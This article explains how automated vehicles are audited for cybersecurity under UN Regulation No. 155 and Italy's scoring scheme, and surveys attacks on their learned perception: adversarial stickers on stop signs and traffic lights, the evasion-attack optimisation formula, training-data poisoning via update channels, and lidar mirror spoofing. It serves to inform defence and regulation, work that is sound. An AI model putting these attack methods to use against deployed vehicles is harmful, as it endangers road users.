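# Cybersecurity audits of automated vehicles and the security of their onboard AI

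## How an automated vehicle works and where an attacker can reach it

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle that can perform the whole driving task itself, at least under some conditions. It relies on sensors, computers and a growing number of learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. An attacker who interferes with any of these may be able to change how the vehicle moves on a public road. Authorities in many countries therefore examine, before sale, how the manufacturer manages cyber risk and whether the vehicle's protections work. The main international rule for this is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). These examinations originally focused on networks, software and cryptographic keys. Whether they also cover the learned components depends partly on what those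 components do and how an attacker can reach them.

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, using the scale defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Up to Level 2, a human drives and the system at most assists. From Level 3 upward, the system performs the complete driving task, though at Level 3 a person must be ready to take over. A Level 4 vehicle needs no driver under certain conditions, such as on a given type of road, while a Level 5 vehicle would drive anywhere at any time. The robotaxis of the American company Waymo are the usual example of Level 4. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) reserves "automated" for Level 3 and "autonomous" for Levels 4 and 5, whereas SAE's term "automated driving system" covers all three.

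### One braking decision, from sensor to brake

When a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, several of an automated vehicle's sensors register the movement, each with its own weaknesses. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, 2021), a report from the EU's cybersecurity agency and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), compares these sensors. Cameras record colour and texture at up to about 100 metres, but they give poor estimates of distance and perform worse in bad weather or low light. Lidar sends out laser light and measures the reflections, which gives precise shapes at up to about 200 metres but no colour. Radar measures relative motion in almost any weather but locates objects poorly from side to side.

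The localisation software works out the vehicle's position and heading on a digital map of lanes, crossings and traffic signs. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this map as another input alongside the sensors.

The perception layer combines the sensor streams (sensor fusion) into a list of objects, each with a class, a position and a velocity. In this example, the list should contain a pedestrian. If it does not, the later layers will not brake for one, however well they work. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) divides the rest of the chain into prediction, planning and control. Prediction forecasts where each road user will be over the next several seconds. Planning computes a trajectory for the vehicle, here one that stops short of the pedestrian's path. Control converts that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands,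 and keeps correcting them as the vehicle's motion drifts from the plan.

The brake command then travels over the car's internal network to the electronic control unit (ECU) for the brakes. A modern car contains dozens of ECUs, small computers that each run a function such as the brakes, the steering or the airbags. The network is very often a Controller Area Network (CAN) bus, a shared line on which every attached unit receives every message. A CAN message in its basic form carries a label for its content but nothing that proves who sent it. The brake ECU picks out the messages with the relevant label and applies the brakes.

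Only part of this chain uses machine learning. Fernández Llorca and colleagues find that AI predominates in localisation, perception, planning and the interfaces with passengers and other road users, but less so in control. They count prediction as part of perception and consider machine learning the most promising approach there too. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes path planning as mostly rule-based in vehicles with a separate module for each layer, while Fernández Llorca and colleagues see deep learning taking over. Both can be right, since manufacturers build very different vehicles. The ECUs at the end of the chain mostly run conventional software, the part cybersecurity examiners know best.

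### Training and inference

A learned component is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In the notation f(x; θ), x is the input, such as a camera image, and θ is the full set of parameters. During training, an algorithm uses a large set of examples to adjust θ step by step, so that the outputs come closer to the right answers, such as "pedestrian" for a picture of a pedestrian or the path a human driver took on a recorded trip. Inference is the use of the trained function on new inputs, with θ fixed.

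Training normally takes place in a data centre and inference in the car. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a small driving model with 68 million parameters, which its developers trained in under a day on a single machine with eight processors. Commercial systems start from much larger models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company first trains "teacher" models too big to run in a vehicle, then uses them to train smaller "student" models that do. The model an examiner finds in the vehicle is therefore the end product of a long training process carried out elsewhere.

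An attacker can manipulate the input during inference or corrupt the training examples beforehand. Defending a trained sign detector is also difficult because no line of its code states that a red octagon means stop. Dede and colleagues describe such rules as implicit and grounded in the statistical analysis of large collections of data. A reviewer who finds a wrong output therefore cannot simply correct a faulty line.

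### Modular and end-to-end designs

A vehicle with a separate component for each layer has a modular design. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this design is attractive because each module has a clear objective and its failures are relatively easy to interpret. Problems arise between modules. A perception module may do well on detection tests that have little to do with good driving, and the planner may receive a delayed or simplified version of the scene that lacks information the sensors recorded.

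An end-to-end model replaces most or all of this chain with one learned mapping from sensor data to a driving output, typically a trajectory. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) presents DrivoR, a research model of this kind from the car-parts supplier Valeo. DrivoR compresses images from several cameras into a description of the scene, generates candidate trajectories from it, and scores them on criteria such as safety, comfort and efficiency. The vehicle follows the candidate with the best score. Training DrivoR requires no labelled boxes around cars and pedestrians, and the model outputs only trajectories and scores, so an examiner has no list of objects to check.

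In practice the two labels overlap. Many end-to-end systems keep structured intermediate steps, as Guan and colleagues point out, and train them together towards the final driving behaviour. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov as saying that "end-to-end" describes a training strategy, not an architecture. In Waymo's own system, for example, error signals pass back through the whole network during training, but the network still outputs recognisable objects at intermediate stages, and engineers can compare these with what was really in the scene. An examiner therefore learns much more from asking which intermediate outputs exist than from the label "end-to-end".

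Waymo also runs a separate onboard layer that verifies each proposed trajectory before the vehicle follows it. This is a sensible safeguard against bad choices by the planner, but how much it helps against an attacker depends on where it gets its perception data. If it uses the same perception outputs as the planner and an attacker has corrupted them, it may approve a dangerous trajectory that appears safe.

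### Threat, vulnerability and risk

"Threat", "vulnerability" and "risk" have separate meanings in vehicle regulation, though people often use them interchangeably. UNECE defines a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, an organisation or an individual. A vulnerability is a weakness in an asset or mitigation that one or more threats can exploit. Risk is the potential that a given threat will exploit the vehicle's vulnerabilities and so harm an organisation or an individual.

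In the pedestrian example, forged messages to the brakes would be a threat, and a brake ECU that accepts any message with the right label would be a vulnerability. The risk is the potential for the forged messages to exploit that vulnerability and keep the vehicle from stopping. These terms also seem to apply to learned components, where the vulnerability might be a pedestrian detector that a certain pattern on a coat can mislead. Mitigations can add vulnerabilities too, for example when a manufacturer protects its messages with a secret key but stores the key carelessly.

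### Four routes of access

**Remote connections and back-end servers.** Vehicles exchange data with the manufacturer's servers, other vehicles and roadside equipment, and many receive new software over the air. JRC's *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022) describes the best-known demonstration of a remote attack, which Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek presented in 2015. The two security researchers took control of a widely sold car model over the internet. Servers deserve at least as much attention as the cars because one server may serve a whole fleet. UNECE's list of attack routes includes company staff misusing their access.

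An attacker who gets onto the CAN bus, part of the vehicle's internal network, can send messages that other units accept as genuine, or flood the bus so that real messages arrive late or not at all. To limit the damage, manufacturers divide the network into segments joined by gateways. In an example from UNECE, an attacker crosses an unprotected gateway between a truck and its trailer to reach another segment and send arbitrary CAN messages.

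Attackers can also combine routes. JRC recounts that in 2019 the Keen Security Lab of the Chinese company Tencent entered a commercial car's computer system remotely through software flaws and then turned the steering wheel from a distance. The car had Level 2 driver assistance, so it was not an automated vehicle in the strict sense.

An attacker can mislead an automated vehicle by changing the physical scene in front of its sensors. JRC researchers put a sticker on a stop sign, and a sign-recognition system classified the sign as the end of a speed limit. This is an evasion attack, which changes a trained model's input to make it give a wrong output. Dede and colleagues stress that such attacks may need no access to the vehicle's internal systems. Placing the sticker requires no access to a computer system, but preparing the attack may. JRC notes that an attacker does not need to know the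 model's inner design, but describes the attacker as gaining access to the computer system to observe the model's outputs.

Manufacturers keep retraining the AI models in their vehicles on new data, some of it from vehicles on the road. JRC warns that an attacker who tampers with the channel between vehicles and manufacturer could insert corrupted examples into the training data (known as poisoning), and that the manufacturer would then distribute the altered model to its customers by over-the-air update.

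Suppliers matter for the same reason, because a manufacturer may build on a model that another company trained. NVIDIA, for example, published the parameters of its driving model Alpamayo 1, but KE:SAI points out that it released neither the training recipe nor the 80,000 hours of driving data. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with the data, but a company that builds on Alpamayo 1 can test how the model behaves without being able to inspect what it was trained on.

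### What authentication can protect

Encryption hides the content of a message from anyone who lacks the key. Authentication lets the receiver check where the message came from. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from the message, and the receiver checks the code and discards the message if the code is wrong. A counter inside the message lets the receiver reject a genuine message that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

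These tools suit remote connections well. A vehicle that checks codes will refuse an update from a fake server, and UNECE lists verifying the authenticity and integrity of received messages as the mitigation for forged messages from outside. The same technique works on the internal network, where it lets a brake ECU reject commands from a device that an intruder has plugged in. For malicious CAN messages, however, UNECE says only that manufacturers should consider measures to detect them.

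Neither protection is complete. Anyone who steals the key can produce valid codes, and so can an insider who holds it legitimately. Flooding works even if the receiver rejects every message, because rejected messages still occupy the line. But each of these cases involves a sender, a key and a check that either passes or fails, and a tester can try to get past the check.

A vehicle cannot authenticate a road sign cryptographically, because a genuine sign holds no secret that an altered one lacks. The manufacturer can encrypt and authenticate the link between the camera and the computer, but this protects the image only after the camera captures it. If someone puts a sticker on a stop sign, the computer will still receive an authenticated image of the altered sign.

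The defender can try to make the model harder to mislead, or can check its output against another source. These checks work better for some objects than for others. Lidar can confirm that there is a sign by the road, but it doesn't record colour, so it is little help in reading the sign. A map that includes a stop sign would contradict a camera that misreads it, but the map won't include a temporary sign that road workers put up that morning. Pedestrians are easier to check for, because lidar and radar can detect a body even when the camera misses it, unless the attacker also sends those sensors false signals (sensor spoofing).

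Authentication only partly protects training data and supplied models. A valid signature on a model file shows that the file has not changed since the supplier signed it, but gives no information about the examples used to train the model. UNECE lists a similar problem among its software threats, in which someone manipulates the software before the update begins and the update process itself then works correctly.

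## What a cybersecurity audit is, and how it differs from an assessment and a test

In everyday use, "cybersecurity audit" can mean anything from interviews at a manufacturer's offices to an attempt to hack a parked car. Engineers and regulators distinguish between audits, assessments, penetration tests and type approval because they cover different things and can lead to opposite conclusions about the same manufacturer.

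An audit examines how far an organisation's processes achieve their objectives. The main guide to such audits in the car industry is *Road vehicles — Guidelines for auditing cybersecurity engineering* (ISO/PAS 5112), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 2022. It takes its definition of an audit from ISO/SAE 21434, the engineering standard for vehicle cybersecurity.

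An assessment is a judgement on the cybersecurity of a product, such as a braking system or a single component in it. In a penetration test, specialists attack a product, with its owner's permission, to find out whether they can get past its protections. Type approval is an authority's legal decision to permit the sale of every vehicle built to one design.

The brake ECU from the previous section accepts any message with the right label. An auditor would ask whether the manufacturer has a procedure for finding such weaknesses and whether its engineers follow it. An assessor would study the design, the risk analysis and the test results to judge whether the protection is adequate. A penetration tester would send the ECU forged messages and check whether the brakes respond. The approval authority would then decide, based on all the evidence it has, whether the manufacturer may sell the car.

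Penetration testing is one of several kinds of testing. Italy's transport ministry, in its *Methods and criteria* (2022) for UN Regulation No. 155, lists it next to vulnerability scanning, which searches for weaknesses, and fuzz testing, which feeds a system large numbers of malformed inputs. An audit can also use test results, since ISO accepts results from past projects as evidence that a company applies its processes. Unlike a tester, the auditor uses them to judge those processes, so a failed test that led to a prompt repair may count in the manufacturer's favour.

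Official bodies use these terms inconsistently. UNECE calls the examination of the manufacturer an "assessment", while the Italian ministry calls it an audit and keeps "assessment" for the vehicle. The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), the British approval authority, describes the whole of Regulation No. 155 as "audit based" in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. So when a company announces that it has passed a cybersecurity audit, it may be unclear whether the examiners looked at the company or the car.

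### ISO/PAS 5112

ISO/PAS 5112 adapts ISO's general guidelines for auditing management systems to the car industry. It covers how to run an audit programme, how to audit a cybersecurity management system (CSMS), what evidence to provide and what an auditor needs to know. The audit criteria follow the objectives of ISO/SAE 21434, and an annex contains a sample questionnaire. A company can use the guidelines to audit itself (a first-party audit) or a supplier (second-party), and an outside body can use them to certify a company (third-party).

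ISO/PAS 5112 covers audits only at the level of the organisation. It expressly gives no guidance on assessments and refers readers to ISO/SAE 21434 for judging a product. An auditor could therefore follow it fully without opening an ECU or testing a learned component on a single image. Whoever plans the audit may take into account the specific risks of the company's products, so a supplier of perception software could well face questions about its training data, but only if the planner thinks to include them.

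ISO is preparing a second edition, a Technical Specification that will replace the 2022 document. The draft keeps the same scope, including the statement that it gives no guidance on assessments. ISO moved the draft to the approval stage on 28 April 2026.

### The procedure under UN Regulation No. 155

Before a manufacturer can get approval under Regulation No. 155, an authority examines the manufacturer and certifies its cybersecurity management system (CSMS). An authority or technical service then examines each vehicle type.

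To get a certificate for its CSMS, the manufacturer sends the approval authority documents that describe the system and a signed declaration that it has the necessary processes and will maintain them. The authority or its technical service then checks this. VCA does so partly by interviewing people involved.

Under UNECE's requirements, the CSMS must cover development, production and the post-production phase, which ends only when no vehicle of the type is still in use. The manufacturer has to show how it:

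- manages cybersecurity within the organisation;
- identifies risks to its vehicles, then assesses, categorises and treats them;
- verifies that it is managing those risks appropriately;
- tests the cybersecurity of a vehicle type;
- keeps the risk assessment current;
- monitors for attacks and new vulnerabilities, and responds to them;
- provides data for analysing attacks, whether or not they succeeded.

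The manufacturer must also show that it will deal with threats within a "reasonable timeframe" and manage its dependence on suppliers. UNECE does not specify the timeframe in days. In Italy, manufacturers propose their own deadlines and must be able to justify them.

If the result is satisfactory, the manufacturer receives a certificate of compliance, valid for at most three years. The authority may check at any time whether the manufacturer still meets the requirements, and must withdraw the certificate if it does not. The manufacturer must report any change that affects the certificate.

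A manufacturer with a valid certificate can apply for approval of a particular vehicle type. The application describes the relevant systems, the outcome of the risk assessment, the protective measures (mitigations), and the tests and their results. The manufacturer may keep some additional material on its premises if it lets the examiners inspect that material. It must provide enough information for a proper check even when trade secrets are involved, and the examiners must keep that information confidential.

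The risk assessment is the main part of the file. UNECE requires it to be "exhaustive" and to cover the individual elements of the vehicle, their interactions and their links to outside systems. The manufacturer must consider every threat on the regulation's list and any other relevant risk. It must then put proportionate mitigations in place and, before approval, test whether they work.

The authority or technical service first checks the documents, for example to see whether the manufacturer has collected the necessary information from its suppliers and designed in appropriate protections. It then tests a vehicle of the type to verify that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented. It may do this alone or with the manufacturer. It tests a sample, concentrating on the risks rated high in the risk assessment, but may test others.

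Examiners have to sample, but this rule gives the manufacturer's own risk ratings a great deal of influence over what they test. If the manufacturer rates the risk from altered road signs as low, a technical service has less reason to put an altered sign in front of the car. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer did not perform an exhaustive risk assessment, but someone has to notice the omission first. The vehicle test is also narrower than a general search for weaknesses, because its stated purpose is to confirm documented measures.

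The authority must also refuse approval if the manufacturer left identified risks without proportionate mitigation, tested too little, or failed to secure any dedicated environment for aftermarket software, or if the authority lacks sufficient information. If the certificate later expires or the authority withdraws it, the vehicle types that depended on it may also lose their approval.

According to VCA, only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under Regulation No. 155, and they must pass security requirements on to the suppliers that could introduce a risk. When a manufacturer buys a learned component from another company, the authority therefore relies largely on what the manufacturer can find out and put in a contract. In April 2026, the United Kingdom presented a concept for approving components separately, according to the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs.

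The two examinations can also take place in different countries. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022) lists the acceptance of foreign CSMS certificates as an open issue at that year's workshops of approval authorities. In May 2026, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom proposed that an authority should refuse type approval unless it had issued the certificate itself. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026), they wanted a more holistic assessment and clearer reporting duties.

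This is sensible in that an authority that has audited the manufacturer knows where its processes are weak and can look for the consequences in the car. The main objection is practical, since a CSMS covers the entire company and many manufacturers seek approvals from several authorities. Comments submitted in April also pointed out that no such restriction applies to certificates for quality or environmental management. The UN working party was still reviewing the matter in September 2026. That month it also adopted a draft supplement clarifying the regulation's scope, and a vote on the supplement is due in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) reproduces the session report).

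### How Italy scores an audit

Each authority decides what minimum performance it expects, since UNECE does not set a pass mark. The authority shares its method and criteria with the other authorities through a UN database at least 14 days before it first grants an approval using them. The others then have 14 days to comment. In its *Circolare protocollo 27422 del 02 09 2022* (2022), the Italian ministry reported that its criteria had drawn no comments.

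The Italian criteria assign the two examinations to different bodies. The approval authority, a division of the ministry, audits the CSMS with a commission of three: a chair, a cybersecurity expert and an expert in management systems. A technical service examines the vehicle with a team made up of a manager, a cybersecurity expert and a type-approval expert. Either team can have two members if one person is qualified for two roles. The ministry also limits the time for each step.

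| Step | CSMS audit, maximum days | Vehicle type, maximum days |
|---|---:|---:|
| Check that the CSMS certificate is valid | – | 2 |
| Review the documents | 6 | 3 |
| Prepare the examination | 5 | 2 |
| Examine on site | 5 | 3 |
| Repeat tests on the vehicle | – | 2 |
| Write the report | 2 | 2 |
| Communicate the findings | 1 | 1 |
| Issue the certificate or approval | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **21** | **17** |

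The cybersecurity expert needs a master's degree in engineering or architecture (or an equivalent), a professional licence, five years in a technical service, and at least 40 hours of training on Regulation No. 155 and ISO/SAE 21434. The ministry doesn't require knowledge of machine learning, though an individual expert may have it, and technical services normally bring in outside experts for the vehicle tests.

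During a CSMS audit, the commission gives each item on a checklist 2, 1 or 0 points. A process that exists and operates gets 2. One that is incomplete, undocumented or only occasionally in operation gets 1, and one that does not exist or does not operate gets 0. The result depends on the average, M, and on whether there are any zeros:

- **Pass:** M is at least 1.7 and there is no zero.
- **Pass with reservations:** M is at least 1.4 but below 1.7, and there is no zero. The manufacturer must correct the problems and undergo an additional audit, which the commission holds only once.
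- **Fail:** M is below 1.4, or there is at least one zero.

Suppose a checklist has 20 items and a manufacturer scores 2 on 15 of them and 1 on the other five. The total is 15 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 35 and the average is 35/20 = 1.75, so the manufacturer passes. If one of the five incomplete processes turns out not to exist, its score falls to 0, the total to 34, and the average to 1.70. That average still reaches the threshold, but the manufacturer fails because of the zero.

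Under the zero rule, a manufacturer cannot make up for a missing process with good marks elsewhere, but it can make up for incomplete ones. If there are no zeros and a proportion p of the items score 1, the average is M = 2 − p. A manufacturer can therefore pass with up to 30% of its processes incomplete, and pass with reservations with up to 60%. Because the items all have the same weight, a half-finished process for testing vehicles lowers the average by the same amount as a half-finished process for keeping the risk assessment up to date.

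The real CSMS checklist has 14 items. A manufacturer with ten 2s and four 1s averages 24/14, or about 1.71, and passes, while one with nine 2s and five 1s averages 23/14, or about 1.64, and passes with reservations. The ministry's report form also adds a point if an outside company carried out the tests, which would lift the second manufacturer to 24/14 and a full pass. This is a reasonable incentive for independent testing, but it is odd that the point can offset a weakness in an unrelated process.

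A manufacturer can't earn a 2 just by documenting its procedures. According to the ministry, a manufacturer doesn't meet the requirement for managing cybersecurity if its staff often bypass the processes for business reasons. It doesn't meet the testing requirement if it accepts vendors' claims without checking them, or assumes that its vehicles are secure because no problems have been found so far. The commission visits the manufacturer partly to see the processes in operation. After certification, the authority returns for a surveillance audit at least every twelve months.

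The examination of the vehicle type uses a shorter checklist of eight items and has no "reservations" category. The average must again reach 1.7 without a zero, which allows at most two 1s. The vehicle must also do well in physical tests. The technical service chooses which tests to repeat under its own supervision, based on the risk analysis and the results that the manufacturer or accredited laboratories have already obtained. The manufacturer's earlier choices therefore matter even more than under the regulation itself, because a technical service that only repeats tests won't try an altered stop sign unless someone tried one during development.

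These criteria are version 1.0, from July 2022, and appear to be the current ones for Regulation No. 155. The ministry still uses the method. Ministero delle infrastrutture e dei trasporti's *Regolamento ONU (UNECE) n. 156* (2026), which sets criteria for the related regulation on software updates, uses the same scores, thresholds (1.4 and 1.7) and rule on zeros for auditing a manufacturer.

### Sound processes, vulnerable car

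Imagine a manufacturer with a valid certificate whose engineers follow every procedure. Its new model nevertheless lets forged messages reach the brakes.

When the technical service discovers this before approval, the authority must refuse to approve the model if the manufacturer identified the risk but failed to implement a proportionate mitigation, or did not test the mitigation sufficiently. The manufacturer can keep its certificate and use it when applying for other models, since a single flaw doesn't prove that its processes are unsound. But if the flaw led the authority to discover that engineers routinely skipped the risk analysis, the authority could re-examine the CSMS, and would have to withdraw the certificate if the system no longer met the requirements.

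If nobody discovers the flaw, the authority will probably approve the car. This can happen even when the examiners are careful, since they may have read the right documents and tested a sensible sample that happened not to include the vulnerable ECU. The manufacturer's audit result would still be correct about its processes, but a buyer couldn't infer from it whether this car was secure.

### Secure car, poor records

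Now imagine a small manufacturer whose car defeats a strong team of penetration testers. Its engineers are excellent, but they write almost nothing down.

Under the Italian scheme, a process that operates without documentation gets 1 point. A company with only such processes would average 1.0 and fail, and a single missing process would also be enough to fail it. Without a certificate, the company cannot obtain approval for a new vehicle type, however well the car did in the penetration test. Even with an earlier certificate, the authority would have to refuse approval if the company provided too little information to assess the car.

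The test result shows only that one team found no way in with the time and methods it had. Without records, the authority can't tell which attacks the engineers considered, whether the cars built next month will have the same protections, or who will act when someone publishes a new attack. The company may not know either once the engineer who understood the brake ECU has left.

The authority needs evidence from both audits and tests, because a car may be insecure even if its maker does well in an audit, and a good test result doesn't establish that the maker can keep the car secure. Regulation No. 155 is right to let the authority refuse approval over a poor result in either.

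### Arguments for and against auditing processes

One reason to audit processes is that cars stay on the road for many years while attackers keep developing new methods. A test evaluates a vehicle as it is on the day. A working process for monitoring and response can deal with weaknesses unknown at the time of approval, and it covers all of the manufacturer's models.

Time is another reason to check whether the manufacturer's engineers search properly for unknown weaknesses. An Italian technical service has at most three days on site and two days for repeating tests on a vehicle with dozens of ECUs, which is too little time to search the whole vehicle itself. The engineers work on the car for years and have access to all of its code.

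The argument is arguably even stronger for learned components, because their training is over before the technical service sees the car. Testing the finished vehicle won't reveal who was able to change the training data or how the manufacturer checked a model it bought from a supplier, whereas an auditor can ask about both.

A company can follow a process perfectly and still overlook a threat. A manufacturer might have a thorough procedure for identifying risks to its networks and keys, but never consider what happens when someone puts a sticker on a stop sign. The Italian criteria call for processes that consider all probable sources of risk, so an auditor who knew about evasion attacks could mark the procedure down. But an auditor with 40 hours of training on the regulation and ISO/SAE 21434 might see a complete, well-run process and award it 2 points.

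The Italian scheme's points measure whether a process exists and operates, so critics can also object that audits reward paperwork. That is partly unfair, because the scheme expects manufacturers to know how effective their processes are and to confirm that their protections work. But a process that finds two weaknesses a year can earn the same full marks as one that finds two hundred, and an auditor would struggle to say which is better without knowing how many weaknesses there were to find.

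Authorities also set their own minimum performance levels, so the same CSMS might pass in one country and receive reservations in another. Sharing criteria through the UN database helps only if other authorities read them critically. The 2026 proposal to have the same authority issue both the certificate and the approval would prevent a manufacturer from using a lenient authority's certificate elsewhere, but the manufacturer could still apply to the lenient authority for both.

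Most of these objections are to relying on an audit alone, which Regulation No. 155 does not do. The objection about overlooked threats is harder to answer. Vehicle testing is supposed to catch what the audit misses, but the examiners base their choice of tests largely on the manufacturer's risk assessment, which comes from the same processes they audited. If those processes leave out attacks on learned components, the tests may well leave them out too.

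### Self-certification in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal motor vehicle safety standards instead of seeking type approval, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards. *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tesla certified its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, without petitioning for an exemption. NHTSA is now examining the process and technical data behind that certification for up to 1,000 vehicles. Amazon's Zoox did petition for an exemption for its robotaxi and received approval in July 2026 for limited commercial use. The Cybercab dispute concerns the missing controls, not cybersecurity, but it illustrates a difference in timing, because under Regulation No. 155 Tesla would have had to convince an authority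 before selling the car.

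## Attacks on perception: altered scenes and false sensor signals

Academic researchers have published many attacks on the perception of automated vehicles. Their experiments are a good guide to what a manufacturer's risk assessment should contain, and examiners base much of their testing on that assessment.

In an evasion attack, the sensor normally records an altered scene correctly but the model misreads it, whereas sensor spoofing makes the recording itself wrong. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies published from 2019 to 2025. Of these, 17 are about cameras, 17 about lidar, seven about radar and seven about the software that combines sensor data.

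### The formula for an evasion attack

An evasion attack leaves the parameters θ of a trained model f alone and adjusts the input. In the standard form, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

max L(f(x + δ; θ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, such as a camera image stored as a list of pixel values, and y is the right answer, such as "stop sign". L is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from y. The change δ has one entry for each pixel value, ‖δ‖ measures its size, and ε is the largest size allowed. A common measure is the biggest change to any value. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, no value can change by more than 8, which most people wouldn't notice. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as "green" for a red light, instead minimises the loss for that answer.

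A simple model shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values (now on a scale from 0 to 1) by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and outputs "stop sign" if the total is above zero. For an image of a real stop sign, the total is 2. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.03 in the harmful direction lowers the total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3, to −1, so the model no longer outputs "stop sign". Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and typically moves the total by only about 0.03, a hundred times less. A model can therefore pass many tests with noisy images and still be easy to attack.

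In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) consider a similar explanation plausible for real networks, although these are far more complicated. If they are right, the weakness may be built into the technology, so better training data alone may not remove it.

An attacker with white-box access knows θ and can calculate how each pixel affects the loss. An attacker with black-box access does not know θ, and often develops the attack on a publicly available substitute model, hoping it will transfer to the real target.

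### What a physical attack must survive

Nobody standing on a pavement can adjust every pixel in a passing car's camera. They can put up a sticker or a poster, which may be as conspicuous as they like but covers only part of the scene. The attacker then has to choose one printed pattern p that works in many images:

max over p of the average of L(f(A(p, x, t); θ), y)

The operation A places the pattern in image x under viewing conditions t, and the average covers many images and conditions. *Fool the Stoplight* (Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues, 2025) describes its attack on traffic lights with an operation of this kind.

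An adversarial pattern is hard to make effective at every distance, because it fills more of the image as the car approaches. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) re-created a well-known 2018 attack with white-box access and tested it outdoors. The attack hid a stop sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres, but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. The car's viewing angle also changes as it approaches, which makes the pattern look narrower.

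Lighting and printing can also weaken these attacks. On a test road under an overcast sky, patterns made by Pavlitska and colleagues could cause the system to classify a red light as green, though not consistently. Under a bright, clear sky, they only lowered the system's confidence. In an earlier experiment, one pattern caused a false green detection in digital images, but when printed it only stopped the detector from finding the red light. Results on stored images therefore can't replace results on a road.

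### Attacks, vandalism and ordinary errors

If a sticker hides so much of a stop sign that human drivers also struggle to recognise it, this is vandalism, and the remedy is a new sign. If people recognise the sign at once but the model misses it because someone designed the sticker to have that effect, this is an evasion attack. If a band's advertising sticker happens to confuse the model, this is an ordinary model error rather than an attack.

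An examiner usually can't know who put a sticker on a sign or why, but can check whether its pattern contributes to the model's failure by testing a plain sticker of the same size in the same place. If the model fails with the plain sticker too, it is bad at reading partly covered signs.

A weakness in perception can cause accidents even if no attacker exploits it. In their 2026 risk analysis, Pavlitska and colleagues separate poor generalisation (failure on scenes unlike the training data) from poor robustness (failure after small changes, including deliberate ones). They list an attacker who exploits poor generalisation by putting an unfamiliar object in front of the car. *PaniCar* (2025) covers a similar case, in which emergency-vehicle lights disturb the perception of driver-assistance systems. A real ambulance would do this unintentionally, but an attacker could presumably use similar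 lights to cause trouble.

An image of a pedestrian projected on the road is harder to classify. The camera correctly records light coming from the road, so under the definitions used here the projection alters the scene and the attack is evasion. Khan and colleagues instead classify images projected onto signs as signal spoofing. A laser aimed straight into the camera is spoofing by any definition. The label matters less than which other sensors could detect the attack. A projected pedestrian has no height, so a lidar should measure only flat road.

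Mirror attacks have features of both altered scenes and false sensor signals. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes attacks in which mirror-like surfaces add objects to a lidar's measurements or remove them, and calls this "passive" spoofing. The attacker sends no signal but alters the scene so that the lidar's own pulses return by a different path. As with false signals, the sensor's measurements are wrong before any trained model processes them. An audit that covers only "malicious signals" or only "adversarial images" could miss these attacks.

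### Road signs

In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues used printed stickers and posters to hide stop signs from research models and to make the models detect signs that weren't there. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition, carried out under real driving conditions. It did not establish how many of the cars on sale were vulnerable.

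Wang and colleagues addressed this in a study for NDSS 2025, a security conference. They tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States, on the roof of a car park. They re-created three published hiding attacks, developed each on two public detectors, and applied the patterns to a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, which makes five pairs of car and sign. With three attacks and two detectors, this gave 30 combinations, and the researchers drove each one three times at 5 mph. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

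All the cars recognised all the clean signs. The attacks never hid the sign in 28 of the 30 combinations and hid it in all three runs of the other two, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred between models. Both successful combinations involved the stop sign and the same car. One used a pattern from Eykholt and colleagues' method, and the other used one from a 2019 attack.

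The low average suggests that a random published pattern is unlikely to defeat a random car. However, the vulnerable car failed to recognize stop signs every time with two of the six patterns. A serious attacker would buy or rent that model, try several patterns, and keep the one that works.

The small number of runs also limits what the failures can show, since an attack that fails three times out of three could still have a true success rate as high as about 63% (at the 95% confidence level). None of the test signs had a plain sticker, but the other four patterns on the vulnerable car's stop sign serve as a partial control. They failed, which suggests that covering part of the sign wasn't enough by itself.

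#### Cars that remember signs

To find a reason for the low success rate, Wang and colleagues then displayed a sign in front of each stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking software discards a hidden object after about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

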